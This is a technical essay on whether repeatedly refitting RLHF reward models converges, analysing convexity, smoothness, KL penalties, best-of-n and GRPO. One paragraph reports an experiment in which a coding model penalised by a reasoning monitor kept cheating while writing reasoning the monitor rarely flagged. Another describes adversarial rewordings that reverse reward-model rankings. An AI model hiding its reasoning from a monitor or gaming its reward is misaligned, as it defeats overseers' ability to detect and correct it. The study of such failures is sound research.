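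Other features could differ between two responses but rarely do in the current policy's output. Suppose a feature is 1 for an answer in English and 0 for one in French, and the reference policy writes half its answers in each language. Only mixed pairs, with one answer in each language, add curvature for this feature's weight. If English answers score 1 point higher, 39% of the trained policy's pairs are mixed when τ = 1, but only 0.009% are when τ = 0.1, which makes the curvature about 4,300 times smaller. With a realistic number of comparisons, the training set would probably contain no mixed pairs, and the loss would be exactly flat in this weight.

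This kind of flat direction can do harm because the weight still affects the next policy. The data no longer determine how the reward model scores French answers, but the reference policy can write them, so a different score could lead the next policy to write them again.

How developers choose the pairs also matters. In their analysis of pairwise comparisons, Gauthier and colleagues take one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. With this method, half the pairs in the example would be mixed, however strongly the trained policy favored English.

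### Confidence flattens the loss

The factor σ′(m) equals p(1 − p), where p is the model's predicted chance that the winner wins. It falls quickly as the model becomes more confident:

| Margin | Predicted chance | σ′(margin) | Share of the curvature at margin 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 100% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 42% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.02% |

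If the weights can grow without limit, so can the margins, and no positive γ holds for all φ even when the features vary in every direction. Limiting the weights helps only a little: if the limit keeps every margin below 10, γ is at least about 0.00005 times the smallest eigenvalue of E[d dᵀ], which measures how much the responses vary in the direction where they vary least.

Disagreement among judges keeps the margins moderate. If judges split 75 to 25 on a pair, the best margin for it is 1.1, where σ′ is 0.19. A frozen AI judge that always gives the same verdict on a pair doesn't limit the margin this way. If the head can reproduce all of that judge's verdicts, doubling the head's weights always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimizer and the refit map G is undefined.

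Smoothness is easier to satisfy for a linear head. The gradient for one comparison is −(1 − σ(m))d. If the distance between two comparisons is the distance between their vectors d, the gradient changes by at most 1 + ‖φ‖‖d‖/4 per unit of distance, which is finite if the weights and features are bounded. But β doesn't shrink along with γ as the model grows confident. On a confident mistake, 1 − σ(m) is close to 1, so a change in d still changes the gradient by about the same amount.

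### What a penalty buys and what it costs

The standard remedy is to add an L2 penalty, (λ/2)‖φ‖², to the loss. The penalty raises the curvature by λ in every direction, including the flat ones, so γ is at least λ. Even the loss on a single comparison becomes strongly convex, as the theorem's original definition requires. Perdomo and colleagues suggest this kind of penalty for losses that are convex but not strongly convex, and they used one in their simulation of a bank.

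The penalty biases the fitted weights toward zero. In the language example, suppose judges prefer the English answer in 90% of mixed pairs and half the pairs are mixed. Without a penalty, the best weight on the English feature is log 9, or 2.20. It falls to 2.15 with λ = 0.001, 1.84 with λ = 0.01, and 0.92 with λ = 0.1. At 0.92, the reward model predicts that judges prefer the English answer in 72% of mixed pairs instead of 90%.

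A small λ causes little bias, but the theorem then covers few loops. If the loss is otherwise flat in some direction, γ is exactly λ. With λ = 0.001 and β = 1, the theorem covers only loops with ε below 0.001, in which changing the weights by 1 moves the average comparison by less than 0.001 in feature space.

Refitting can fail to converge in the language example even with the penalty. When λ = 0.01, τ = 0.1 and the first batch comes from the reference policy, the first refit gives English a weight of 1.84. The policy trained on it writes about one answer in 100 million in French. The next batch therefore has essentially no mixed pairs, so the penalty alone sets the weight, at about 0. The policy then writes half its answers in French again, and the next refit gives a weight of 1.84 again. The loss is smooth and strongly convex, but the data change far too much with the weight for a γ this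 small.

### Full networks have many equally good settings

Most developers train more than the head. For a general reward model, Gauthier and colleagues give the gradient of the loss on one pair as (P_φ − P\*)∇m. Here m is the first response's lead in score, P_φ is the model's predicted chance that the first response wins, and P\* is the true chance. Differentiating once more and averaging gives

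H(φ) = E[σ′(m) ∇m ∇mᵀ] + E[(P_φ − P\*) ∇²m].

The left-hand term has the same form as the linear head's Hessian and is never negative. The right-hand term is zero for a linear head, because ∇²m is zero when the scores are linear in the parameters. It multiplies the model's prediction errors by the curvature of the scores. When the errors are large, this term can make the total curvature negative in some directions.

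A symmetry of neural networks also rules out strong convexity, whatever the data. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the parameters but none of the scores. A network with two hidden layers of 32 units has about 7 × 10^70 such rearrangements. A strongly convex loss has only one minimizer, so swapping two units would have to leave that minimizer unchanged, which is possible only if the two units have identical weights.

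This argument still applies with an L2 penalty, because rearranging the weights doesn't change the sum of their squares. A strong enough penalty could make the whole network's loss strongly convex, but then every unit in a layer would be a copy of the others at the minimum, and the layer could do no more than a single unit.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have continuous symmetries too. Part of each attention layer multiplies the features by two weight matrices in a row. Rotating the output of one matrix and applying the opposite rotation to the input of the next leaves the scores and the size of the weights unchanged. The loss is therefore flat along these rotations at a minimum, even with an L2 penalty.

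When many parameter settings minimize the loss, "the best fit to the data" no longer identifies one reward model. Perdomo and colleagues allow an arbitrary choice among them, but in practice the starting weights, data order and random seed determine which one a training run reaches. The next reward model therefore depends on more than φ, so G is not well defined.

Wolf and colleagues start every refit from the same checkpoint. If developers also fixed the seed, each dataset would lead to one particular reward model, but slightly different datasets could still lead to distant ones, which a contraction doesn't allow. Two refits can also end far apart in their weights and still give every response the same score. They then train the same policy, so the loop has settled in every way that matters to users. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the scores, which suggests measuring distance between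 predictions instead of parameters.

### A direct check of the Hessian

Gauthier and colleagues assume strong convexity so that the reward model has a single best response to each policy. They checked the assumption numerically in a simulation without text. Their reward model was a network with two hidden layers of 32 units, which scored points in a ten-dimensional space. They trained it with squared error against the true utility of each point, using the 50 most recent samples.

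They computed the Hessian every 50 iterations over a run of 4,000, which gave 81 checkpoints. The smallest eigenvalue of a Hessian is the lowest curvature in any direction, so γ can't exceed it. This eigenvalue was negative at every checkpoint, reaching −10.2.

One negative value would have been enough to show that the loss is not strongly convex everywhere. The result isn't surprising, because the network has 1,441 parameters and 50 samples can give the never-negative part of the Hessian curvature in at most 50 directions. In the remaining directions, only the error term contributes, and it can have either sign. An L2 penalty would have to add more than 10.2 to the curvature to make it positive in every direction at the worst checkpoint, which is about 10,000 times the weight decay of 0.001 used in the experiment.

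The figure of −10.2 does not apply to language models. The true utility in the simulation reaches 10, so a squared-error model can be wrong by several points, and the error term grows in proportion to that error. In the Bradley–Terry loss, the error is a difference between two probabilities, so it never exceeds 1.

The check also doesn't measure the curvature at a minimum of the loss. No direction can have negative curvature at a minimum, but at least one did at each of the 81 checkpoints, so the reward model was not at a minimum at any of them. The simulation updates the reward model a little at a time instead of minimizing the loss exactly.

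Gauthier and colleagues also tested whether the negative curvature undermined their correction to policy training, which in its exact form requires the inverse of the Hessian. A version that leaves out the Hessian to save computation pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means identical directions. This supports their shortcut but doesn't show whether refitting converges. In discussing limitations, they write that strong convexity "does not hold globally for overparameterized neural reward models". Overparameterized networks have more parameters than they need to fit their data.

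### How far apart are two texts?

Smoothness in the parameters is a milder problem. If the activation functions have no kinks and the weights stay bounded, the gradient changes at a bounded rate, though that bound may be very large for a deep network. Smoothness in the data is harder to define, because responses are strings of words and someone has to choose how to measure the distance between them.

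One way to measure the distance between two texts is to count the words that differ. Any two different texts are then at least 1 apart, so β is finite whenever the gradients are bounded. But adding "not" to an answer can reverse its meaning at a distance of only 1, and β must be large enough to allow for that. A harmless rewording of a long answer, meanwhile, may count as a distance of 50.

Distance between the features of a frozen language model works well for a linear head, as the bound above shows. The difficulty then lies in ε, which has to measure how far the policy's answers move in that feature space. When developers train the whole network, the features change with every refit, so the distance would have to come from another model that stays fixed.

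A distance based on meaning seems the most natural choice, since it would place paraphrases close together. β would then be moderate only if the reward model treated paraphrases almost alike, and there is evidence that current reward models don't.

In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), researchers searched for small rewordings that reverse a reward model's ranking of two responses. They started with pairs that the model ranked correctly and used its gradients to find the five tokens (words or word pieces) in each response that most affected the score. GPT-4o then reworded the text at those places without changing the meaning. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping once the worse response scored at least as high as the better one. On pairs from a public harmlessness dataset, the search reversed 41% and 38% of the correct rankings of two leading open Skywork reward models,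 and 53% of those of Beaver-7B, a model trained for safety. On question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it reversed 60% to 64%.

The TruthfulQA figures deserve less weight. Before any rewording, the Skywork models ranked only 28% of those pairs correctly and Beaver-7B only 14%, so the search began with a small and unusual group of pairs. The rewordings may also sometimes change what matters to a judge. In one published example, a calm reply to someone who drinks to feel better is reworded to open with "Wow", which a person might well like less.

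These rates also don't measure how often ordinary rewording would reverse a verdict, because the researchers searched for edits that would reverse it. A search is still the right test for smoothness, because the theorem's bound has to hold for every pair of data points, including the worst, and because policy training is itself a search for wording that scores higher.

Edits not tailored to a particular model can also reduce accuracy. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes reWordBench, a benchmark that rewords or reformats existing test pairs in 28 ways, and reports large drops in accuracy even after minor edits. Some of the 28 edits imitate everyday noise and may alter the meaning slightly. *RMGAP* (2026) is a benchmark for 24 model configurations with 7 to 685 billion parameters. It scores ranking consistency across paraphrased prompts separately from accuracy, because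 a model can pick the best response every time and still reorder the others.

If a paraphrase moves the predicted chance from above one half to below it while the judges' preference stays the same, the factor P_φ − P\* changes, which affects the gradient that the theorem is about. But the change may be tiny, for instance from 51% to 49%, and a search that stops at the first reversal will find many such small changes. The evidence shows that paraphrases can change which response wins, but it doesn't give a value for β.

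### What can hold near a minimum

The loss is strongly convex and smooth for a linear head with an L2 penalty, provided distance is measured between frozen features. A deep reward model's loss is not strongly convex globally, and no known distance between texts gives a useful global smoothness constant β. A weaker version of each condition may still hold near a particular minimum.

If the network has reached a minimum where it predicts the judges' choices accurately, the errors P_φ − P\* are close to zero, and so is the term that can make the curvature negative. The remaining term is positive in every direction that changes the margins between responses the policy writes. The loss can therefore have a positive γ in some neighborhood of the minimum, except in directions that change no scores, such as the rotations in a transformer. If the network can't represent the judges' preferences, the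 errors don't vanish and the argument is weaker.

A local γ helps only if each refit stays within that neighborhood. This is plausible if each refit starts from the previous reward model, but restarting from an early checkpoint may lead to a different minimum. A local β has to cover only the texts that policies near the stable one would write. It could still be large, because small edits can reverse verdicts, and two similar policies can easily differ by such edits.

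The KL coefficient τ also affects the local γ. When τ is small, the policy's responses to a prompt become more alike, so their feature differences shrink and the loss flattens. A small τ also makes the policy change more when the scores change, which raises the curvature required for convergence.

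## How strongly do the policy's outputs respond to a change in the reward model?

The sensitivity ε has to cover every step between a change in the reward model and the resulting change in the judged data. If the judges' standards stay fixed, those steps are policy training and sampling. The closed-form policy π_φ responds more or less strongly depending on the KL coefficient τ. For a real policy, the strength of the response also depends on how long training lasts and where it starts.

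### A bound for the closed-form policy

The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of responses. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that have no response in common. If two reward models' scores differ by at most Δ on every response, the total variation distance between their closed-form policies is at most Δ/(2τ).

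The proof considers any set of responses, such as all those longer than a page. Switching reward models multiplies the factor exp(r/τ) for each response by something between e^(−Δ/τ) and e^(Δ/τ). The odds of the set (its probability divided by the probability of everything else) therefore change by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/τ), so the log-odds change by at most 2Δ/τ. A probability is the logistic function σ of its log-odds, and the slope of σ never exceeds 1/4, so the set's probability changes by at most (1/4)(2Δ/τ) = Δ/(2τ).

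Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves the same bound for policies trained with an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. Xu treats each token as a separate action, which adds a factor to the bound. This factor disappears if the whole response counts as one action. Adding τ · log π_ref to both reward models turns the entropy bonus into a KL penalty without changing the difference between the models, so the bound also holds in the KL case.

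The largest change that can actually occur is tanh(Δ/(2τ)). Two equally likely responses reach it if the first leads by Δ under one reward model and trails by Δ under the other. For Δ = 0.01, the figures are:

| KL coefficient τ | Bound Δ/(2τ) | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 0.9999 |

A lead of 0.01 corresponds to a predicted 50.25% chance of winning. At τ = 0.001, two reward models that both predict nearly even odds for a comparison can therefore produce policies with almost nothing in common.

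The scores also have to be close on every response the reference policy could produce, which is a much stronger condition than being close on average. Suppose one reward model gives every response the same score, and a second gives the same scores except on one kind of response, which it scores 2 points higher. If π_ref produces that kind of response once in a million times, the two models' scores differ by an average of 0.000002 on its output. But with τ = 0.1, switching to the second model multiplies the odds of that kind of response by e^20, about 485 million, so such responses make up 99.8% of the new policy's output.

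### A case where ε is exactly 1/τ

The factor 1/τ appears even when ε is computed exactly, so it is not just a product of a loose proof. Let each response be a single number y, let the reference policy be N(0, 1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the reward be w·y. The closed-form policy is proportional to exp(−y²/2 + wy/τ), which is N(w/τ, 1). Raising w by 1 shifts every response by 1/τ, so the Wasserstein distance W₁ between the two policies is 1/τ and ε is exactly 1/τ. If the reference policy has standard deviation s, the shift is s²/τ, because a more varied reference policy gives training a wider range of responses to select from.

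In general, a small change in the reward shifts the average of any feature of the responses by the covariance between that feature and the change, divided by τ. In the earlier example, where the reference policy writes half its answers in English and half in French, let p be the trained policy's share of English. Increasing the reward's weight on English raises p at a rate of p(1 − p)/τ per unit of weight. With τ = 0.1, this rate is 2.5 when the two languages get equal reward but only 0.00045 when English gets 1 point more, because the policy then answers almost always in English and its responses hardly vary in language.

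When the policy responds weakly, the curvature of the loss is also small, so the weak response doesn't make convergence easier to guarantee. The loss gets its curvature from mixed pairs, whose share is 2p(1 − p), so both the response and the curvature contain the factor p(1 − p). With English ahead by 1 point, the ratio of the change in the share of mixed pairs to the curvature rises from about 2 to about 51 as τ falls from 1 to 0.1.

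### From scores to parameters

The definition of ε compares data with parameters, so the bound on policies needs two conversions. A data point contains two responses, which doubles the bound to Δ/τ. Multiplying this by B, the largest possible distance between two data points, gives a bound on W₁. And if L is the most that any score can change per unit of change in φ, then Δ is at most L‖φ − φ′‖. Together,

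ε ≤ BL/τ.

For a linear head on frozen features of length at most 1, L is 1. The difference between two feature vectors has length at most 2, so two such differences are at most 4 apart and ε is at most 4/τ. With 1,000 features and no L2 penalty, γ is at most 0.001, because the responses' limited variation is spread over 1,000 directions. Since β is about 1 or more, this bound guarantees convergence only if τ is above 4,000. If scores range from −10 to 10, a policy trained with such a large τ differs from the reference policy by at most 0.00125 in total variation, or about one response in 800, so the guarantee covers only policies that training has hardly changed.

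L can be much larger for a deep network. In a toy network that multiplies its input by 24 weights in a row, one per layer, the slope of the score with respect to the first weight is the input times the product of the other 23 weights. For an input of 1, the slope is 1 if every weight is 1, about 66 if every weight is 1.2, and about 8.4 million if every weight is 2. Real networks contain normalization layers and shortcut connections that limit this growth, but L still has to hold for the worst response at the worst allowed parameter setting.

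The distance between two reward models' parameters also doesn't reliably predict how much the policy's responses will differ. Swapping hidden units can change φ a lot without changing any responses, but a much smaller change in φ that favors one language over another can change most of them.

### When the penalty vanishes

As τ approaches zero, the closed-form policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Xu proves that any rule for picking one best response is discontinuous wherever a finite number of responses tie for first place, because an arbitrarily small change in the reward can break the tie. Splitting the probability equally among m tied responses doesn't remove the discontinuity, since the slightest advantage for one of them still changes the policy by (m − 1)/m, or 0.9 for ten responses. Such a jump can leave refitting with no stable point, as in the earlier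 example where the outcome flips at φ = 1/2.

Xu also interprets several observed changes in trained models as jumps of this kind. In one experiment, researchers penalized a coding model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that the monitor rarely flagged. Xu acknowledges that the size of this change in the reward is unknown, so the result could be either a jump or an ordinary reaction to a large change.

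### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection optimizes against a reward model without training the policy. The reference policy generates n responses, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters, so doubling every score doesn't change the output. But when the top scores are close, a tiny change can put a different response first and replace nearly all of the output text.

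In the language example, suppose the reward model scores every English answer 0.0001 higher than every French one. With n = 8, the system returns an English answer unless all eight candidates are French, which has probability 1/256. If a refit puts French ahead by 0.0001, the system returns a French answer with probability 255/256. The total variation distance between the two policies is 254/256, or 0.992. This distance would be the same for any smaller lead, so the change in the policy can exceed any fixed multiple of the change in the scores.

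Tracking the KL divergence from the reference policy would not reveal this problem. The divergence is only 0.67 for both policies, because even always choosing one of two equally common languages produces a divergence of at most log 2, or about 0.69.

Averaging over prompts sometimes smooths out the jump. If English's lead over French is spread evenly between −1 and 1 across prompts, changing each score by at most 0.01 can reverse the ranking on only 2% of them. But if a single weight in the reward model determines the lead on every prompt, the rankings all switch together. The jump also matters less if the competing answers are paraphrases, because W₁ depends on how far apart the answers are.

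Soft best-of-n removes the discontinuity by picking a candidate at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), instead of always keeping the best one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that, for rewards between 0 and 1, its average reward approaches that of the closed-form policy with τ = λ, and that the relative gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Soft best-of-n also has the bound Δ/(2λ) for every n, because the proof of the Δ/(2τ) bound applies to any fixed set of candidates if the uniform distribution over them replaces π_ref, and averaging over sets of candidates can't increase the distance.

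Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyze the same kind of choice, where users pick among K outputs with probability proportional to exp(s · reward). They prove that the distribution of chosen outputs changes by at most 2s · e^(4s) per unit of change in the users' preferences. At s = 1 their bound is about 109, while the bound of s/2 from the argument above is 0.5. Both bounds grow without limit as s increases and users come closer to always picking the highest-reward output.

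### Training that stops early

Reinforcement learning algorithms only approximate the closed-form policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO, a widely used one, as an approximate optimizer for the KL-regularized objective. The Gaussian case shows what difference this makes. If the policy is N(μ, 1), the objective is wμ − τμ²/2. Starting from μ = 0, k steps of gradient ascent with step size η give

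μ = (w/τ) · (1 − (1 − ητ)^k).

The sensitivity is this expression divided by w. It is less than ηk for any positive τ, as long as ητ is below 1, and equals ηk without a KL penalty. With η = τ = 0.01, the sensitivity is just under 1 after 100 steps, 63 after 10,000 steps, and 100 after full training. So when τ is small, the length of training limits the sensitivity more than the penalty does, and a stronger optimizer increases the sensitivity.

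PPO and the related algorithm GRPO also clip their updates. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) explains that clipping constrains the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, which prevents very large updates. This slows changes in the policy but doesn't limit how much it can change over many updates. For example, a probability that starts low enough and rises by 20% per update can grow about 9,100-fold in 50 updates.

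GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt. In the standard form, which *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses as a baseline, it subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, scores of 0.501 and 0.500 then have the same effect on the update as scores of 5 and 0. If a refit reverses the order of the first pair, it also reverses the direction of the update, much as in best-of-n selection. Adding a small constant to the divisor reduces this effect.

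With other algorithms, the spread of the scores can greatly affect the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) compared several reward models across different initial policies. RM-Gemma-2B's scores varied most for every initial policy, and training with it produced the largest increase in its own reward. But the model was inaccurate, and this increase did not lead to a higher true reward. Two refits that rank all responses alike but spread their scores differently could therefore produce different policies after the same number of steps.

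### Random variation between runs

Training twice against the same reward can produce two different policies. *PRIOR* (2026) repeated GRPO training of a vision-language model with three random seeds from each of two starting checkpoints. The standard deviation of accuracy across five benchmarks was 0.19 percentage points for one checkpoint and 1.08 for the other, and it reached 3.36 points on a single benchmark. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same accuracy reward scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on one behavioral measure. Changing the seed made a larger difference than switching to an alternative reward. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of this variation. The rewards in these papers were not preference reward models refitted on the policy's output, but sampling and optimization are random in RLHF too.

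With this noise, each training run produces a different distribution D(φ) for the same φ. As with sampling error, refitting can only come near the stable point. If G multiplies distances by q and noise moves each refit by at most s, the distance from the stable point eventually falls to about s/(1 − q) or less. That limit is 2s for q = 0.5 and 10s for q = 0.9.

### Policies that continue from the previous round

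The effect of training on the same rewards depends on the starting checkpoint. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 on identical responses with identical random rewards and got different outcomes. So if each round of RLHF continues from the previous policy, the new data depend on earlier reward models as well as the current one.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, extend the theory to cover this. They replace the distribution map with a transition map, which takes the current model and the previous round's data distribution and returns the new distribution. Here ε limits how strongly the new data depend on either one. A change of 1 in the model, or of 1 in the old distribution as measured by W₁, may change the new distribution by at most ε. Repeated risk minimization then converges if

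ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

The 1 in the parentheses comes from the data's dependence on their own past, and β/γ comes from refitting the model to them. The condition is stricter than ε < γ/β, and Brown and colleagues give an example in which refitting can diverge even when ε < γ/β. The loss is the squared error, so γ/β = 1, and each new outcome is 1 plus ε times the sum of the old outcome and the model's prediction. With ε = 0.6 and a start at 1, the refits are 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and grow without limit. If new outcomes did not depend on old ones, the refits would converge to 2.5.

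Memory is less of a problem when it only delays the reaction. Brown and colleagues describe a transition map that keeps a share 1 − δ of the old distribution and replaces the rest with D(φ). A team that mixes a fixed proportion of old preference pairs into each training set does the same. Their general theorem doesn't cover slow replacement, such as δ = 0.1, because the dependence on the past alone is then 0.9. But if q = εβ/γ is below 1 for the map D, the old data contribute at most 1 − δ times the previous distance from the stable distribution, and the new data at most δq times it. Each round therefore multiplies the distance by at most 1 − δ(1 − q). With δ = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the guaranteed reduction is only 5% per round, but refitting still converges.

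Stopping training early reliably limits the policy's reaction to a change in the reward model only if each round also restarts from the reference policy. In the Gaussian case with τ = 0.5, suppose each round of training covers a tenth of the distance to the fully trained policy, and each refit sets w to the average response plus a constant. If every round restarts from the reference policy, a difference in w shrinks to a fifth of its size each round. If training instead continues from the previous policy, a difference in the average response grows by 10% each round, because the effects of many short rounds add up. Early stopping can work without restarts when the loop overshoots. For example, if each refit sets w to a constant minus the average response, continuing from the previous policy multiplies the difference by 0.7 in size each round, so refitting converges even though full training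 in every round would make it diverge.

Under some procedures, the data never settles, even with a fixed reward model. In the Gaussian case without a KL penalty, each round of k steps adds ηkw to the policy's average response. A penalty that measures distance from the previous round's policy allows the same drift, adding w/τ per round if each round trains to the optimum. Brown and colleagues' theorem excludes such cases because it requires that repeatedly using one reward model bring the data to a fixed distribution. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses a KL penalty but periodically resets the reference policy during long runs, so the penalty's effect depends on when the last reset happened.

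Developers could also wait for the data to settle before refitting. Brown and colleagues tested this in a version of the credit simulation with three groups of applicants, who reacted to the bank's current model, the previous one, or the one before that. Refitting every third round required fewer refits than refitting every round when ε was 1 or 25, but took more rounds in total. For RLHF, waiting would mean training the policy against the same reward model for longer before collecting new judgments.

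*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) studies a related problem in which users adapt slowly to a policy that a developer keeps retraining. Its new method waits between retrainings and pools samples from several deployments, and in simulations it converged significantly faster than the alternatives. The paper's guarantees apply to policies with a finite table of states and require regularization that grows with the number of states to the power 5/2. For a language model, every possible preceding text is a separate state, so the required regularization would be extremely strong.

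All these results assume a limit on how strongly the past affects the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops that assumption and lets each round's data depend in any way on all earlier models.

### What published pipelines reveal

Published KL coefficients differ widely, even among recent, similar algorithms. *iGRPO* (2026) compared values from 0 to 0.001 for training on reasoning tasks, found only small differences, and adopted 0. *Target Policy Optimization* uses 0.04 in its GRPO baseline and 0.001 for grade-school math problems. It also reports that removing the penalty made GRPO collapse when the reward came only at the end of a task. If rewards and penalties had the form assumed above, the bound Δ/(2τ) would be informative only for reward models that differ by less than 2τ on every response, which is 0.08 at τ = 0.04 and 0.002 at τ = 0.001.

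These coefficients come from training on tasks with checkable answers, so they don't show which values teams use with learned reward models. They are also hard to compare without knowing the scale of the rewards, because multiplying all rewards and τ by 10 leaves the closed-form policy unchanged. The baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* also penalizes distance from a recent copy of the policy instead of a fixed reference.

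A lower penalty coefficient doesn't always make training less stable. In *Where to Look* (2026), a model that had to navigate to a target viewpoint succeeded 24.8% of the time before GRPO training, 15.0% after training with a coefficient of 0.05, and 9.4% after training with 0.01. The weaker penalty evidently let the policy move further from a better starting point. But in *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025), training remained stable with a coefficient of 0.001, while with 0.04 the model produced long and often nonsensical responses for about 200 steps.

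A more direct test would retrain the reward model with another seed and measure how much the resulting policy changes. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) comes close to this test but doesn't measure the distance between the resulting policies. It provides good evidence that reward models that perform similarly on familiar data can give very different rewards when used for alignment. It also reports that optimizing against one reward model may not raise the reward from another trained on the same data. Ensembles whose members differed in their pretraining seeds generalized better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, which suggests that pretraining causes much of the disagreement.

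No one appears to have published a measurement of ε for a language-model pipeline. Brown and colleagues see no clear way for an institution to verify in practice that its data follow a fixed transition map, let alone to determine the map's sensitivity. Language-model developers have an advantage over banks because they can train policies against as many reward models as their budget allows without releasing the policies. They could train several policies against each of two similar reward models, check whether outputs differ more between the two groups than within them, and divide the extra distance by the distance between the reward models' parameters. This would give only a lower limit on ε, which is the largest such ratio over all pairs of reward models, and a small sample could easily miss the pairs that reverse a near-tie.

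## Can convergence be proved without strong convexity in the parameters?

A deep reward model's loss isn't strongly convex in its parameters, but the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the scores the model predicts. Mofakhami and colleagues compare models by their predictions, and their convergence proof requires strong convexity only in those predictions. But the proof also needs a stricter limit on how much the data can change when the model changes, and the set of available models has to be convex.

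### From parameters to predictions

For a reward model, the prediction on a pair of responses is the margin, m_φ = r_φ(x, y) − r_φ(x, y′). The distance between two reward models is then the root mean square difference between their margins:

‖m_φ − m_φ′‖² = E[(m_φ(x, y, y′) − m_φ′(x, y, y′))²].

This distance suits RLHF better than distance between parameters, because the margins fully determine the closed-form policy. Two networks that differ only by a swap of hidden units have the same margins, so the distance between them is zero. Mofakhami and colleagues argue that none of the major applications of performative prediction justifies measuring sensitivity with respect to parameters.

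They measure the change in the data with the Pearson χ² divergence, the average squared relative change in probability:

χ²(D′, D) = E_D[(p′(z)/p(z) − 1)²].

If half the data become 10% more likely and the other half 10% less likely, χ² is 0.01. Because χ² compares only probabilities, it doesn't require a distance between texts. The drawback is that replacing an answer with a paraphrase counts as much as replacing it with its opposite.

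χ² is infinite if D′ contains data that D never produces. Closed-form policies with bounded scores avoid this, since each of them gives some probability to every response that π_ref can write. A sampling method that discards unlikely tokens could bring the problem back.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem has five assumptions. The base distribution is the data before any model is deployed, and ε and γ now refer to predictions.

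1. The data respond mildly: χ²(D(φ′), D(φ)) ≤ ε‖m_φ − m_φ′‖² for all φ and φ′, with the distance averaged over the base distribution.
2. The squared distance between two models over the base distribution is at most C times their squared distance over the data that any model induces.
3. The loss is strongly convex in the prediction, with constant γ.
4. The slope of the loss with respect to the prediction never exceeds M.
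5. The function class is convex: for any two models in it, some model in it predicts their average, or any other weighted average.

Under these assumptions,

‖m_G(φ) − m_G(φ′)‖ ≤ (√(Cε) · M/γ) · ‖m_φ − m_φ′‖.

If the factor is below 1, repeated risk minimization converges to a single set of predictions, though the parameters may keep changing.

The proof resembles that of Perdomo and colleagues. Let g and g′ be the margins after refitting to D(φ) and D(φ′). Because the class is convex, every model on the straight line between g and g′ is available, so the loss on D(φ) can't fall at first as one moves from g toward g′. The same holds for g′ on D(φ′). Combined with strong convexity, this gives

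γ‖g − g′‖² ≤ E_D(φ′)[(g − g′) · ℓ′(g′)] − E_D(φ)[(g − g′) · ℓ′(g′)],

where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss and the distance is taken over D(φ). The right side averages one function over two distributions. The slope is at most M, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the difference is at most M‖g − g′‖ · √χ². Assumption 1 replaces √χ² with √ε‖m_φ − m_φ′‖, and dividing by γ‖g − g′‖ leaves the factor √ε · M/γ. The constant C appears when the distance on the left is converted to the base distribution.

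The Wasserstein distance W₁ could not replace the χ² divergence in this theorem. In a counterexample from Mofakhami and colleagues, the model has one parameter, a number a between 1 and 3, and predicts ax/ε for an input x. Deploying a moves every input to εa, and the loss is lowest when the prediction is 3.75, so the best refit is 3.75/a. If a starts at 1.5, the refits alternate between 2.5 and 1.5 forever. When ε is small, the inputs move very little between refits, but the predictions are so steep that they still change a lot. The χ² divergence between the datasets that the two models produce is infinite, so the theorem doesn't cover this case.

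### Neural networks are not a convex class

A linear head satisfies the fifth assumption because averaging the weights of two heads averages their margins. A network of fixed size generally doesn't, because averaging the outputs of two networks with 32 hidden units each usually takes a network with 64.

Mofakhami and colleagues published the theorem in 2023 without this assumption. An erratum refers readers to a corrected version that includes it.

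Without convexity, a tiny change in the data can move the best fit a long way. Suppose the class contains only two models, one that always predicts +1 and one that always predicts −1, and the loss is squared error. The best fit is +1 if the average outcome is 0.001 and −1 if it is −0.001.

The corrected paper has a second result for classes that aren't convex but can approximate the ideal predictions to within an error κ. The limit on the contraction factor is twice as strict, and each refit can add a change proportional to κ. Refitting therefore brings the predictions only into a neighborhood of a stable solution, and this neighborhood is small if κ is small. The second result applies to neural networks, since a large enough network can approximate any sufficiently smooth function. However, both results are proved only for squared error, so neither applies to a deep reward model trained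 with the Bradley–Terry loss.

### The experiment with a neural network

Mofakhami and colleagues tested their theory on the Kaggle credit data, using a network with six hidden units trained with squared error. The network's prediction f lies between 0 and 1 − δ, and the simulated bank rejects an applicant with probability f + δ. A rejected applicant returns with new values for the easily manipulated features, copied from another applicant chosen at random.

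In this setup, ε and C are both 1/δ, M is 1 − δ and γ is 1. The contraction factor is therefore (1 − δ)/δ for a convex class and twice that for the network.

| δ | Factor for a convex class | Factor for the network | Range of rejection probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 90% to 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 70% to 100% |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 3 | 40% to 100% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 18 | 10% to 100% |

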